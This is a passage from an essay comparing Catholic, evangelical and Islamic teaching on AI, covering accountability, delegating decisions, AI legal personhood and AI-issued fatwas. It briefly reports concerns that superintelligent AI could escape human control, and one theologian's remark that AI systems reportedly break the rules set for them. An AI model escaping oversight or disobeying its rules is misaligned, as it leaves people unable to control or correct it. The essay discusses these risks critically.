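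In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that no. 99 is in tension with no. 98. He asks how Leo can know that AI systems understand nothing if nobody knows how they represent things internally. A defender could reply that we can recognise a puppet without knowing how its strings run. But the defender would then need a separate reason to think that AI is like a puppet, and Leo's description of machine learning as "statistical adaptation" is not one. Häggström notes that the brain also consists of particles that individually understand nothing. He grants that the pope, unlike secular sceptics, has a coherent way out, because Catholics believe that people have immortal souls as well as brains.

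Some Catholics wish Leo had said explicitly that man has an immortal soul and AI does not. According to the Bellarmine Forum's *The One Catholic Truth Magnifica Humanitas Never Said*, the encyclical never states this, and so defends a dignity that a sufficiently advanced algorithm could eventually match. Even if the Forum is right about the wording, other recent documents do make the distinction. The International Theological Commission says in no. 62 that the immortal soul makes the human body a living unity and gives people a transcendence that technology cannot reach.

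Other critics dispute the contrast between embodied people and disembodied machines, which matters more in *Antiqua et Nova* than in the encyclical. A contributor to AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious perspectives to AI ethics, argues that hardware gives AI its own kind of body, which ethicists shouldn't dismiss as morally irrelevant. Filipović objects that people have never approached the truth without tools, so relationships with machines might be part of how they find it. He admits that this objection has limited force, since the drafters are not hostile to technology. It also doesn't affect the rule on delegation, because someone can learn a great deal from a tool and still have to decide for herself.

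If no. 99 is wrong, the argument from accountability still holds almost entirely. A machine that understood its own refusals would still have no money to pay damages and no post to lose. The argument from standing is more vulnerable, since a machine with a conscience would begin to look like the moral agent that no. 39 says it cannot be. Catholics could still appeal to the soul. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, defends human uniqueness without appealing to it. Following the philosopher Cora Diamond, he points out that people give each other names and not numbers, treat the dead with solemnity, and don't regard one another as food even when eating a corpse would harm nobody. He thinks these responses come before any theory of dignity, theological or otherwise. He makes a good case that people matter to one another in a special way, but showing that only people may decide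 one another's cases would take a further argument.

The church might also revise its view. In *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness?*, Raicu points to the encyclical's discussion of how doctrine changes and its apology for the church's role in slavery as signs that the church is open to learning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI, raises a more practical worry in *Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* (2026), which Häggström shares. Both think Leo never discusses the risk of a superintelligent AI escaping human control partly because he denies that machines understand. They fear that people could lose control of decisions they never agreed to hand over, and Leo's rule about which decisions to delegate gives little protection against that.

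### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's software compares her form with her bank records and finds a deposit of 900 euros, which was her brother repaying a loan. The software classes it as undeclared income and sends her a refusal the same night, without any official opening the file.

In the terms of no. 46, the software made a choice without anyone making a decision, but the agency remains responsible. No. 44 requires accountability at each stage, which here includes the legislators who set the income limit, the supplier's engineers who chose to count unexplained deposits as income, and the manager who switched off manual review. Under no. 105, the agency cannot simply tell the woman that the system refused her. The engineers' choice also raises the question in no. 104 about the view of people built into a design, since their software treats a poor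 person's unexplained money as something she is hiding.

Leo's tests for access to services also apply to the refusal. To understand it, the woman has to learn that the deposit caused it, so a letter about "failure to meet eligibility criteria" would not be enough. To contest it, she has to reach someone who can look at the transfer from her brother and reverse the result, preferably before the rent is due. Oversight would mean that someone, ideally outside the agency, checks how often such refusals are wrong.

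Mowshowitz objects in *Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* that Leo demands something of AI decisions that no human mind could provide either, and that Leo should admit this amounts to a ban. Mowshowitz is right if the demand is for a complete account of how the system reached its result. But the woman doesn't need one. Officials have always had to give reasons for their decisions without explaining how their brains produced them, and here it would be enough to name the deposit and the rule. The objection has more force when software produces only a risk score and nobody can state the grounds for it. Leo's tests do seem to forbid an agency to refuse benefits because of such a score.

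Now suppose the deposit really was income and puts her fifteen euros over the limit. She has just left a violent husband, and the law lets officials waive the limit for hardship. Leo, echoing words of Francis that also appear in no. 94, objects that algorithms do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. Mowshowitz replies that AI can take such things into account far better than a law book, and perhaps as well as most humans. He adds that strict rules often serve the poor better than discretion, because the poor lack connections and face undeserved mistrust. For example, he argues that poor students lost places when American colleges dropped a standardised admissions test in favour of "holistic" judgement.

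This is a strong reply to the argument from ability. If software recognises hardship more consistently than tired officials do, the woman has good reason to prefer it. A defender of Leo can say that a machine's waiver is an exception but not mercy, because mercy requires someone who could have refused and who is responsible for the choice, though the woman may reasonably care more about the rent than about whether the waiver counts as mercy.

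Neither document clearly contradicts her. The 2025 note advises caution about delegating such judgements, and the encyclical calls for explanation, appeal and oversight. Together they probably permit an automated refusal if there is a genuine appeal, which is a much weaker requirement than the rule for medical treatment.

The theologian Kirchhoffer told OSV News that human oversight belongs especially at key decision points, and a refusal is surely one. If the agency responds by having an official confirm every refusal, and that official confirms three hundred a day, the official is still deferring to the software. Harcourt warns that practical judgement withers even when an uncritical "human in the loop" remains. It would be better to let the software approve the clear cases and give officials enough time and authority to decide the others, although this costs money and the agency presumably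 bought the software to save it.

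## Evangelical statements on AI as a tool under human responsibility

On delegating decisions, evangelicals (Protestants who stress personal conversion and the final authority of the Bible) tend to start from whom God will judge for a decision, while Catholic teaching starts from what a decision is. The best-known evangelical text on AI is *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptist Convention's agency for ethics and public policy, released it in Washington on 11 April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, including the Convention's president and the magazine's editor in chief.

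### Twelve affirmations and twelve denials

The full text has a preamble and twelve articles, each with an affirmation, a denial and a list of Bible passages. It is available in the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches. Evangelicals had used affirmations and denials before, in three statements on the Bible from 1978 to 1986. *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), a blog post introducing a later statement on AI, names those three as the model for that later statement.

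The denials usually commit a signatory to more than the affirmations do. Article 2 affirms that people should develop technology to relieve suffering, which almost anyone could endorse. It then denies that the use of AI is morally neutral and that technology can meet humanity's ultimate needs, and fewer people would accept these denials.

In Article 1, the signatories affirm that God created each human being in his image, with equal worth, dignity and moral agency. They deny that anyone should use technology to usurp the "dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted solely to humanity, or should assign moral agency to a machine. Dominion is the authority over the earth that God gives human beings in the first chapter of Genesis. Being made in God's image therefore gives people an appointed role as well as worth. The role matters more for questions of delegation, because people appointed to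 a role can't simply pass it on to whoever would do it better.

Article 11 applies this to politics. It states that AI, "even in a highly advanced state", should never receive the governing authority that God granted to human beings alone. The argument rests almost entirely on who has the standing to govern, since the signatories grant that AI may be highly advanced. A town council that let software set its budget would go against Article 11 even if the software produced a better budget.

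In the last article, on the future, the signatories expect AI that "will far surpass many human abilities" but deny that it will ever equal the worth of those who bear God's image. They add that they do not fear what is to come, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan.

### Advice without a transfer of accountability

Article 3 addresses trust most directly. The signatories affirm the use of AI "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making" because, they say, it often matches or exceeds human ability at processing data. They deny that humans "can or should cede" their moral accountability or responsibilities to any AI that anyone will ever create. Their reason is that God will judge only humanity, both for its own actions and for those of the tools it makes.

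The phrase "can or should" combines two claims. The first is that people cannot cede accountability. Suppose a deacon runs a church's relief fund, and software ranks the families who have written to ask for help. He pays the first five without reading any of the letters, and the sixth family loses its home. In the evangelical view, God will hold the deacon accountable for that loss, and no contract, liability law or error rate can change this.

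But this first claim is also less restrictive than it seems. If accountability cannot be transferred, the deacon can delegate and still be accountable for the result, much as an employer is accountable for what an employee does.

The second claim, that people should not cede their "responsibilities", would rule out delegation if it meant that people must perform certain duties in person. The signatories mostly don't specify which duties, though Article 11 names governing and the article on war requires human oversight or review of lethal action. The article on medicine has no equivalent of the Vatican's rule that treatment decisions should never go to AI. Article 5 calls for "continual human oversight" to reduce bias, which a church could provide by auditing the software's rankings every month. The same article also recommends AI for detecting bias in human decisions, so the deacon might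 learn from the software that he has been favouring families he knows.

### Reactions to the 2019 statement

Reviewers outside the ERLC mostly welcomed the statement. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* praised the signatories for making their theology explicit, when much of the debate over AI depends on metaphysical commitments that people rarely examine.

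The critics in Christianity Today were also sympathetic to the statement. David Brenner, a founding member of AI and Faith, found it stronger on theory than on the practical problems of new technology, which seems right given the deacon's case. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text before publication, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. This gap is surprising because the doctrine of the Fall gives evangelicals a ready reason to distrust what people build. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wanted more theological and technological diversity.

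Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical and AI scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, was blunter in *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019). He found it encouraging that religious leaders were considering new technology but called the document disappointing. He is very unlikely to have objected to its low view of machine minds, since he also describes AI as "mindless."

Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director, replied on its website to the complaint that the statement's theology was too narrow. He explained that the narrowness was deliberate because the ERLC did not claim to speak for all evangelicals and wanted to add one perspective to a wider conversation. This is a fair answer to Paulus, but it does not make the statement more practical.

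### The resolution of June 2023

Southern Baptists adopted a resolution on AI as a denomination four years later. It was probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body, according to the Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. Richard Land, who led the ERLC until 2013, reported in The Christian Post (2023) that the messengers approved it overwhelmingly.

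The preamble of the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution gives several reasons for caution that don't depend on how accurate an AI system is. It states that tools come with the values and purposes of their designers and subtly shape how people understand God and themselves. It also states that the Fall has damaged everything people make, including AI, and that developers often pursue profit and efficiency in ways that compromise other people's dignity.

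In the first of seven resolved clauses, the messengers commit themselves to "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Eschatological hope is confidence about how God will end history. In the second, they affirm that the Bible is "more than sufficient" for any ethical question AI may raise. They insist in the third that human dignity be central to any regulation, and in the fourth that Christians shape the technology before its effects arrive.

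In the fifth clause, the messengers ask civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. They accept regulation in principle but propose no law or regulator, and legislators on either side of a dispute could quote the clause. In the sixth, they ask users to be honest and never to deceive others or seek unjust gain or power. This clause concerns trust between people who use AI and gives no guidance on when to trust AI output. The messengers close by confessing that no technology can usurp God's sovereignty.

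### An intern and his summaries

*The Work of Our Hands* is much more practical. The ERLC's researchers work through twelve cases that a pastor might face. In one, a pastor finds out that his church's intern, a seminary student, sometimes has AI summarise theological books and commentaries because he has so much to read.

The researchers advise the pastor that nobody should rely on or trust AI tools to summarise books, but add that using AI is not always wrong. They suggest that the intern take fewer courses, or count some of his coursework towards the internship. They also say he should check his seminary's policy, because he cannot honestly claim to have read a book that a machine summarised for him.

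The researchers give this advice mainly because they think reading changes the reader, so even a perfect summary would deprive the intern of what he came to seminary for. Pope Leo makes a similar point with his comparison to the buried talents. Accuracy is a smaller concern, though the researchers mention elsewhere that AI systems make mistakes and may favour interpretations contrary to Baptist convictions. A critic could ask why the argument about reading doesn't also rule out human-written summaries, which seminarians have always used. The researchers might answer that AI makes skipping the reading so easy that it becomes a habit, but that would only be a difference of degree.

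The ERLC's researchers are more permissive about other work. They think AI can greatly help with church administration, and they allow machine translation for migrants if a native speaker reviews it. For sermons, they recommend using AI only after the pastor has studied the passage himself. This rule is also useful outside churches, because people who see the machine's answer first may never form a view of their own to compare with it.

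The rule also responds to a problem with treating AI as a tool under human responsibility. "We are discipled by our tools," the researchers write. If that is true, the person supervising the software may judge its answers by standards she has picked up from it. The 2019 signatories had denied that the use of AI is neutral, but they didn't draw this conclusion. Other evangelicals give the problem less weight. The Lausanne Movement, an international mission network, calls AI "neither savior nor threat in itself" and says its value depends on how God's people discern, govern and use it.

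In April 2026, pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist agency met in Tennessee to draft guidance for ministers, with Thacker as principal drafter. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) requires ministers to verify all information from AI and to discuss their use of it openly with colleagues and the congregation. It requires verification because these systems "routinely make mistakes", but it calls overreliance an "abdication" of the responsibility that God has given to church leaders.

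### Whether AI will stay a tool

The 2019 signatories assumed that AI is a tool, however capable it becomes. Some evangelical leaders now treat this as something people have to bring about. On 23 October 2025, Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), an American umbrella body, signed a joint statement with other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome. The NAE calls the document the Rome Call, but in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) describes a separate text with five principles, the first of which is accuracy.

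Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the joint statement, whose signatories complain that "authoritative AI systems are subordinating human judgment and agency". They also set a "red line" that nobody should develop superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the public wants it. They write that AI can serve humanity "only by remaining a tool".

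The two views are compatible, because AI could lack any moral standing before God and still escape its owners' control. But the 2019 text offers little help with loss of control beyond the assurance that God's plan will prevail, and the Rome signatories evidently wanted more.

The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel discussed the same danger at an Evangelical Fellowship of India webinar in October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, he described tool-making as part of God's design but warned that technology may come to rule the people it should serve. He also compared AI systems that reportedly break the rules set for them with humanity's disobedience to God in the Bible. This comparison fits poorly with the view of AI as a mere tool, since only an agent can disobey, but Samuel may have meant it only as an analogy.

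*Image and Artifact*, a 2026 statement of 24 articles that names no sponsoring institution, denies that machines can sin or obey. It holds the people who design, deploy and direct them responsible, even when a system is autonomous or opaque: "The plea that the machine did it will be no defense" before Christ. It also argues that people owe a certain kind of "trust", "finality" and "submission" to God alone, so deferring too much to AI is idolatry. This argument can't apply to all deference, or patients would commit idolatry whenever they followed a doctor's advice. It has more force against someone who treats a machine's answer as final.

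Alabama Baptists drew on the same idea at their state convention on 17 and 18 November 2026. Their resolution states that Christians should neither fear AI as a competitor to God nor trust it as a replacement for God or for human wisdom, relationships and responsibility (quoted in Yaffee, *'No machine bears the image of God'*, 2026). The resolution also warns against reliance on chatbots, and the messengers adopted it unchanged, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026).

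### From enthusiasm to refusal

Evangelicals have a strong motive to adopt AI early, because they believe that Jesus commanded them to make disciples of all nations. AI and Faith's *Seoul World Evangelical Alliance (WEA) General Assembly 2025* records a call for delegates to commit to using AI "and every tool at our disposal" for this purpose. The assembly's formal declaration, the WEA's *The Seoul Declaration* (2025), is far more reserved. It names AI only in the introduction, in a list of current pressures, and the delegates commit themselves in general terms to "human-centered, ethical development in technology".

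The WEA Mission Commission has since published *Reimagining AI* (2026), which is longer and warmer towards AI. It compares AI with the Roman roads that carried the early church's message. It cites a survey in which about 70 per cent of leaders were early adopters of AI, and 86 per cent of those saw generative AI as a providential gift. The text gives no sample size, so these figures may reflect who responded more than the views of evangelical leaders in general. Its best example is Bible translation, where using AI to write drafts that people then check has reportedly cut some tasks from thirty years to two.

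The commission insists that human leaders keep final accountability. It recommends "multi-model verification" to catch errors, in which different AI systems criticise one another's answers. This will find some mistakes, but models trained on similar data can make the same error, and a leader who accepts whatever two systems agree on is still deferring to machines.

Some enthusiasts don't object to handing over thinking itself. In Christian Today's *Church must not be ‘backfooted’ when it comes to AI*, a former Google and YouTube employee describes AI as outsourcing "our most prized asset, our intelligence" to a machine, and expects ministry and mission to benefit. The Brentwood drafters also use the word "outsourcing", but for something ministers must not do.

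In *Technology and The Holy Spirit*, the church leader Jessie Cruickshank criticises enthusiasts' proposal to coordinate world mission with AI because it assumes that missionaries' efforts have so far been random and inefficient. She argues that they have been neither if the Holy Spirit has been directing them. Her objection is about who should direct missionaries, so it would stand however well the software planned. But it would also seem to count against the human strategists whom mission agencies have long employed.

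Outright refusal of AI is harder to document. In *AI Ethical Framework*, written for the Lausanne Movement, McGrath (2025) reports that some evangelicals resist AI altogether and regard it as a tool of the enemy. But no major evangelical body discussed here recommends refusal, and the Southern Baptist messengers expressly rejected it in 2023. The closest thing to a practical proposal for refusal appeared in a Baptist outlet in response to Pope Leo's encyclical. In *Conscientious AI objectors*, Sol (2026) describes personnel managers preparing, after the encyclical, for employees who ask on religious grounds not to use AI at work.

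### The comparison with Catholic teaching

Both traditions appeal to the image of God, and the WEA's mission commission urges Protestants to learn from Leo about what it means to be human. But the traditions explain the image somewhat differently. In 2023 the Southern Baptist messengers objected to defining humanity by its capacities and based it instead on a status that God grants. This view avoids an objection that troubles Leo, because if human dignity never depended on understanding, machines that understand would not threaten it.

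The status of being made in God's image does not settle who may make decisions. A newborn has that status, but nobody would let her sit on a jury. To argue from human dignity to human authority, evangelicals have to add moral agency, which seems to be a capacity rather than a status. They could reply that God gave dominion to humanity as a whole and that adults exercise it for everyone. That reply works better for government than for a doctor's choice of treatment.

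Evangelical statements rely more on Scripture than Catholic statements, which cite it alongside councils, earlier popes and philosophers. If the Bible is sufficient, believers always have a standard outside the machine for testing its answers, but they have to interpret that standard. A Catholic who doubts a chatbot's reading of Paul can consult the church's official teaching, while a Baptist can consult her congregation, pastor and commentaries but has no office whose reading is final.

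The sharpest contrast with Catholic teaching on markets is in Article 8 of the 2019 statement, where the signatories treat privacy and personal property as individual rights that neither governments nor corporations should violate, "even in the pursuit of the common good". Catholic social teaching makes the common good central and limits property for its sake. Both evangelicals and Catholics worry about profit at the expense of dignity, but Pope Leo also questions the power of the companies. The evangelical texts concentrate on the conduct of people who build and use AI, and in Article 7 the signatories ask churches to help people who lose their jobs.

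The 2019 signatories also showed more fear of the state. They warned against using AI to subject human autonomy to state power, but accepted its use in policing and surveillance within limits. An article in Christianity Today that week cited China's treatment of minorities as a reason for the statement. American Catholic bishops, in the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), asked Congress for a regulatory framework.

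That gap has narrowed. The National Association of Evangelicals wants "wise and ethical policies" at the state and federal levels and has defended the states' power to regulate AI. In their November 2026 resolution, the Alabama messengers asked elected leaders and developers to be patient enough for people to understand, test and govern AI systems as they develop, which is close to Leo's call for a slower pace.

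## Islamic rulings on AI and on machine-issued fatwas

Islamic jurists usually approach a new technology by classifying uses of it as obligatory, recommended, permitted, discouraged or forbidden. Unlike the Catholic and evangelical texts, the main Islamic ruling on AI consists almost entirely of rules. Jurists explained the view of human beings behind it mostly in papers they wrote beforehand.

### Resolution 258

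The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy adopted Resolution 258, on AI, at its May 2025 session in Doha. The resolution allows people to develop and use AI by default, on six conditions. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful, so a hospital that bought diagnostic software with an interest-bearing loan might be in breach even if the software helped patients. AI must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols. It must protect information, rights and freedoms. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation. Finally, people must use it honestly and transparently and document it properly. The council also recommended further symposiums and a study of whether the law may grant AI legal personality.

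The council doesn't explain why permission is the default, but the usual reasoning is that God made the things of the earth for people to use, so a Muslim may use anything that no evidence forbids. Anyone who wants to ban a new tool therefore has to produce evidence against it. The default doesn't extend to worship, where believers need a religious text to justify adding anything.

Many legal theorists treat this default as a case of *istiṣḥāb*, the presumption that an existing ruling continues until evidence requires a change. At the same session, the council adopted a resolution on *istiṣḥāb*, printed in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025). Under the resolution, which doesn't mention AI, *istiṣḥāb* creates no new ruling, and only a qualified jurist may apply it, after a thorough search for contrary evidence. Default permission is therefore a weak endorsement of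 AI, and the council also started from permission when it ruled on digital games that week.

Permission to use AI also does not oblige anyone to use it. Some Muslim scholars, including Yaqub Chaudhary, defend a right to refuse AI. Resolution 258 is compatible with that view, because a Muslim does not sin by declining to do something that is merely permitted. But this covers only her own use of AI. If her bank or employer uses AI to make decisions about her, she would need a right to object to something they are permitted to do, and the resolution does not give her one.

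### What the council left out

Resolution 258 has no explicit rule on human oversight, deference or delegation. Under it, a hospital could let software decide on treatment without a doctor if the arrangement was lawful, beneficial, properly documented and respectful of patients' rights. The Vatican forbids leaving such decisions to software. A jurist could try to derive limits from the resolution's conditions on harm and rights, but would have to argue for them case by case. The resolution also doesn't settle who must pay when AI causes harm.

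This is surprising, because the jurists' papers for the session discussed responsibility at length. Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 33 papers, one of them by Subri, in the Malay-language study *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*. They class eight papers as dealing with legal capacity, seven with compensation and six with responsibility, and find broad agreement that responsibility stays with people and institutions. They also conclude that the law of compensation needs no new theory to cover AI. The council may have thought the same and seen no need for a special rule.

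Suppose an Islamic bank's automated adviser buys shares in a brewery for a customer who asked for lawful investments only. On the view that Ashaari and colleagues find in several papers, the developer owes compensation if the screening algorithm was defective, and the bank owes it if its staff ignored the warnings. Two papers, one by Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates, compare AI to a riding animal, so that whoever owns or operates the system is liable for the damage, as a rider is. This comparison may leave some victims without compensation, because classical jurists generally didn't hold an owner liable for harm done by an animal that got loose through nobody's fault, and a system that behaves in ways nobody could foresee seems similar.

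Seven papers discuss whether machines may imitate God's creatures, though the council did not rule on this. Two reject robots that look almost exactly human, because they blur the line between people and machines and could confuse believers. The others allow them on various conditions, for example in medicine, or in preaching if nobody comes to venerate them.

Muhammad Al-Issa, head of the Mecca-based Muslim World League, has since gone further than the council did. According to Arab News' *Muslim World League chief calls for ethical framework governing AI*, he wants strict limits on AI in high-risk fields, especially where critical decisions are involved. His speech has no legal force, but it addresses delegation more directly than Resolution 258 does.

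### The Riyadh Charter

Before voting, the council reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World. ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, issued the Charter with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA).

Sources disagree about the Charter's date. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, launched it in Riyadh on 11 September 2024 (Xalq Qazeti, *At Global AI Summit*, 2024). The Fiqh Academy gives 2025, which probably refers to its approval by ICESCO's member states. An abstract for a reprint, ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), places the approval in March 2025, at a session of ICESCO's Executive Council in Tunisia. That session opened on 26 February (ICESCO, 2025), and Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reported by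 2 March that 53 states had approved the Charter unanimously, so the approval came within a few days of the end of February.

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) justifies a separate text by criticising international charters. It says they present their principles as universal but ignore local cultures, stay too abstract because they try to cover every sector, and don't separate public from commercial uses of AI. Its own principles fall into four groups. The overarching principles include "precautionary prudence", and the design principles include dignity, fairness and solidarity. The conduct principles list virtues for developers and users, such as wisdom and competence. The governance principles require human control over AI systems, accountability, and redress and compensation for harm.

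Resolution 258 omits human control and redress, among other things. ICESCO doesn't specify whether human control means that a person decides each case, so the Charter may still allow delegation.

The Riyadh Charter's most distinctive proposal is a principle of "truth and authenticity", which ICESCO presents as more demanding than transparency. A chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and still fill a student's essay with plausible nonsense. Under this principle, AI is judged by whether it adds to human knowledge, which suits ICESCO's work on education, science and culture. Most of the Charter's other principles resemble those of the Rome Call. The resemblance is closer still in the list that MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Partner to Implement Riyadh Charter on AI* (2025) gave when SDAIA and ICESCO agreed to put the Charter into practice. That list includes headings for reliability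 and safety, privacy and security, and accountability and responsibility, but none for human control.

AlMalik, a member of the Academy who chaired the committee that drafted the AI session's decisions, presented the Charter to the jurists in Doha. According to ICESCO (2025), senior scholars there wanted the Charter included in the session's final recommendations and sent to all 57 states of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. But the published Resolution 258 mentions the Charter only among the documents the council had reviewed, and the jurists did not make its principles part of their ruling.

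### Whether AI can be a legal person

The study of legal personality that the council requested concerns an old distinction in Islamic law between the capacity to bear rights and obligations and the capacity to perform valid legal acts. A newborn has only the first, so she can inherit a house but can't sell it until she is old enough to understand what a sale is.

All eight papers on capacity deny that AI is a *mukallaf*, someone whom God's law holds to account, because it lacks mature reason, free will and moral awareness. On this view, AI cannot validly make a contract or perform an act of worship. A minority is more open to giving it limited legal status. Mohamad Akram Laldin of Malaysia sets out three options, in which AI has no capacity, a limited capacity for rights and obligations, or a capacity to act in certain contexts. The law might then recognise its role in managing property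 or carrying out automated contracts, but not in anything that requires intention. Its makers, owners and users would share responsibility.

The minority's case for giving AI legal personality is reasonable, because contemporary jurists already treat companies as legal persons even though companies have no minds. Ashaari and colleagues reply that a company represents people and has a structure of responsibility, which AI lacks. A legislature could address much of this concern about accountability by requiring AI systems to have a registered owner and insurance. Without such rules, owners could use legal personality to avoid liability by telling the brewery customer to sue a program that has no money.

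Ashaari and colleagues also criticise the papers for failing to distinguish narrow systems from artificial general intelligence, but they expect general intelligence to fail too, because it would still have no *rūḥ*, the spirit that God gives to human beings. This objection concerns a machine's standing, whereas the council's resolution on mental illness, adopted at the same session, measures a person's capacity by cognition, discernment and sound decision-making. A machine might conceivably pass that test, but the council was ruling on human patients and had no reason to mention the spirit.

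Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, accept AI in Islamic finance as a supporting tool and hold that accountable people or legal entities remain responsible for transactions it makes on its own. A sale requires consent, however, and nobody consents to a particular sale at the moment software makes it. A jurist could perhaps treat the customer's original instructions as consent given in advance.

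### Why jurists don't accept a machine as a mufti

Jurists discuss deference most directly when they consider whether AI may issue fatwas. They don't object to deference itself, and most expect a lay Muslim to follow a good mufti without working through the legal sources herself. *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (Kutty, 2025), a fatwa published in September 2025, quotes the Qur'an's instruction to ask "those endowed with knowledge if you don't know". Jurists dispute whether a machine can be among those a lay Muslim should ask.

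Islamic law has had rules about who may issue fatwas for many centuries, so the default of permission, which covers matters with no prior rule, doesn't settle whether a machine may issue them. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from Universiti Malaysia Kelantan (UMK), presents the view of Nurul Iman Mohd Zain, a specialist in Islamic law at the university. She argues that a mufti must have mastered the law and the method for deriving it, and must be known for integrity, humility and caution. Software might acquire the learning, but it is harder to see what humility would mean for a program. A system that declines to answer when it is unsure behaves cautiously, which may be all the questioner needs, but classical writers also wanted the mufti to be a good person.

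A woman with diabetes might ask whether she must fast in Ramadan. Jurists agreed long ago that illness can excuse a person from fasting, and a machine can look that up. If she asks whether her insulin pump breaks the fast, someone has to reason from the classical books' rulings on food, drink and medicine, because those books don't mention pumps. Many jurists doubt that AI can do this kind of reasoning, called *ijtihad*, because it requires understanding the law's purposes as well as its texts.

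The mufti also needs to know about the woman herself. He may ask what her doctor advised, whether she has fainted before, and whether she is really asking because her family calls her lazy. In *Fatwā and AI*, a review of earlier research, Ahmed (2024) worries that chatbots lack the empathy and feel for context to adapt an answer to the person asking. Zain adds that a fatwa has to fit the society it addresses. These are good reasons to distrust a system that answers without asking anything, but weaker reasons to distrust one that asks the same questions as the mufti, particularly if he answers strangers by telephone and knows only what they tell him.

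Kutty relies on *isnād*, the chain of people who passed down religious knowledge from the Prophet. He quotes the early scholar Ibn al-Mubarak, who warned that without it people would attribute whatever they liked to religion. If the chain matters because it lets people check where a claim came from, a machine that cites its sources accurately could meet much of the demand. But accurate citations are not enough if the chain also matters because each scholar learned from a trusted teacher, since software has not been a student in that sense. Kutty seems to have both purposes in mind. His rule clearly allows people to rely on information from AI if they can verify it, but not to defer to AI as an authority. This helps scholars more than the diabetic woman, who can check that a quotation is real but would probably need a mufti to judge whether it settles her case.

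The last reason is that a mufti answers to God for what he tells people. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya named his work on the subject after those who sign on behalf of the Lord of the Worlds. Several of the Doha papers apply this to AI. One, by the Jordanian scholar Muhammad Nuh al-Qudah, holds the mufti and the fatwa institution responsible for a mistaken fatwa, and another calls an AI fatwa invalid without human supervision. This argument still allows a mufti to use AI, because he takes responsibility for a machine's draft when he reads and signs it. If he signs without reading, he is still answerable, but the questioner gets a ruling produced by the machine under his name.

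Among Twelver Shia, the requirements for religious authority are even more personal. On the usual view, the senior jurist whose rulings a believer follows must be just, meaning that he reliably avoids serious sin, and a believer choosing a jurist for the first time must choose a living one. A chatbot that worked out its own rulings could hardly qualify. One that only repeated a living jurist's published rulings would be easier to accept, because the believer would still be deferring to the jurist and would trust the machine only to report him correctly, as she might trust a printed handbook.

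### AI as the mufti's assistant

Few of these writers want to exclude AI from fatwa work entirely. Zain would let it organise references from the Qur'an, hadith and legal texts and compare passages. Ahmed points out that chatbots could answer large numbers of questions consistently and reach remote areas that have no mufti. He recommends a partnership in which the mufti still judges what ruling suits each situation. This would be hard to arrange in those remote areas, where people would gain most from automatic answers but have no mufti nearby to check them.

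Abdullah, Shaharuddin and colleagues (2024), in *AI Applications for Fiqh Rulings in Islamic Banks*, held a focus group on AI with ten members of Sharia committees, the panels of scholars who rule on whether an Islamic bank's products are lawful. The ten came from different Malaysian banks, and several also sat on national councils. All believed that AI could help in their field. They hoped it would find and sort references faster, give reasons for rulings and simulate a ruling's effects on particular groups. Their worries included how well it would handle Arabic texts and whether they could verify an answer that came without sources.

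None of the ten expected AI to perform *ijtihad*. One member, ranking the tasks involved, thought AI was best suited to understanding the sources, because legal theory is a structured discipline whose rules a machine could learn. He thought it would be less reliable on the law's purposes, and could offer only clues about present circumstances and the consequences of a ruling. His ranking is more useful to a committee than a flat refusal, since it shows where the machine's work needs the most careful checking.

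Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might produce other findings. The sample is also narrow, because banking scholars may be more comfortable with software than village muftis are. Agreement in a group discussion is weaker evidence than ten separate answers, and most of the questions were about AI "assistants", which may have steered people towards seeing AI as one. The discussion took place by late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the members' view of what AI can't do may be out of date. Scholars also have an obvious interest in concluding that they are irreplaceable. The study is decent evidence that some influential Malaysian scholars welcomed AI's help, but not that they are right about its limits.

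Most members also wanted their colleagues to use the tools, so that everyone would come to meetings equally well informed. Abdullah and colleagues propose that Malaysia's Islamic banks build one shared system. This would save effort but could weaken the committees' ability to check one another. If ten committees consult the same system and it omits a minority opinion, all ten may miss that opinion, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

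### The Cairo conference

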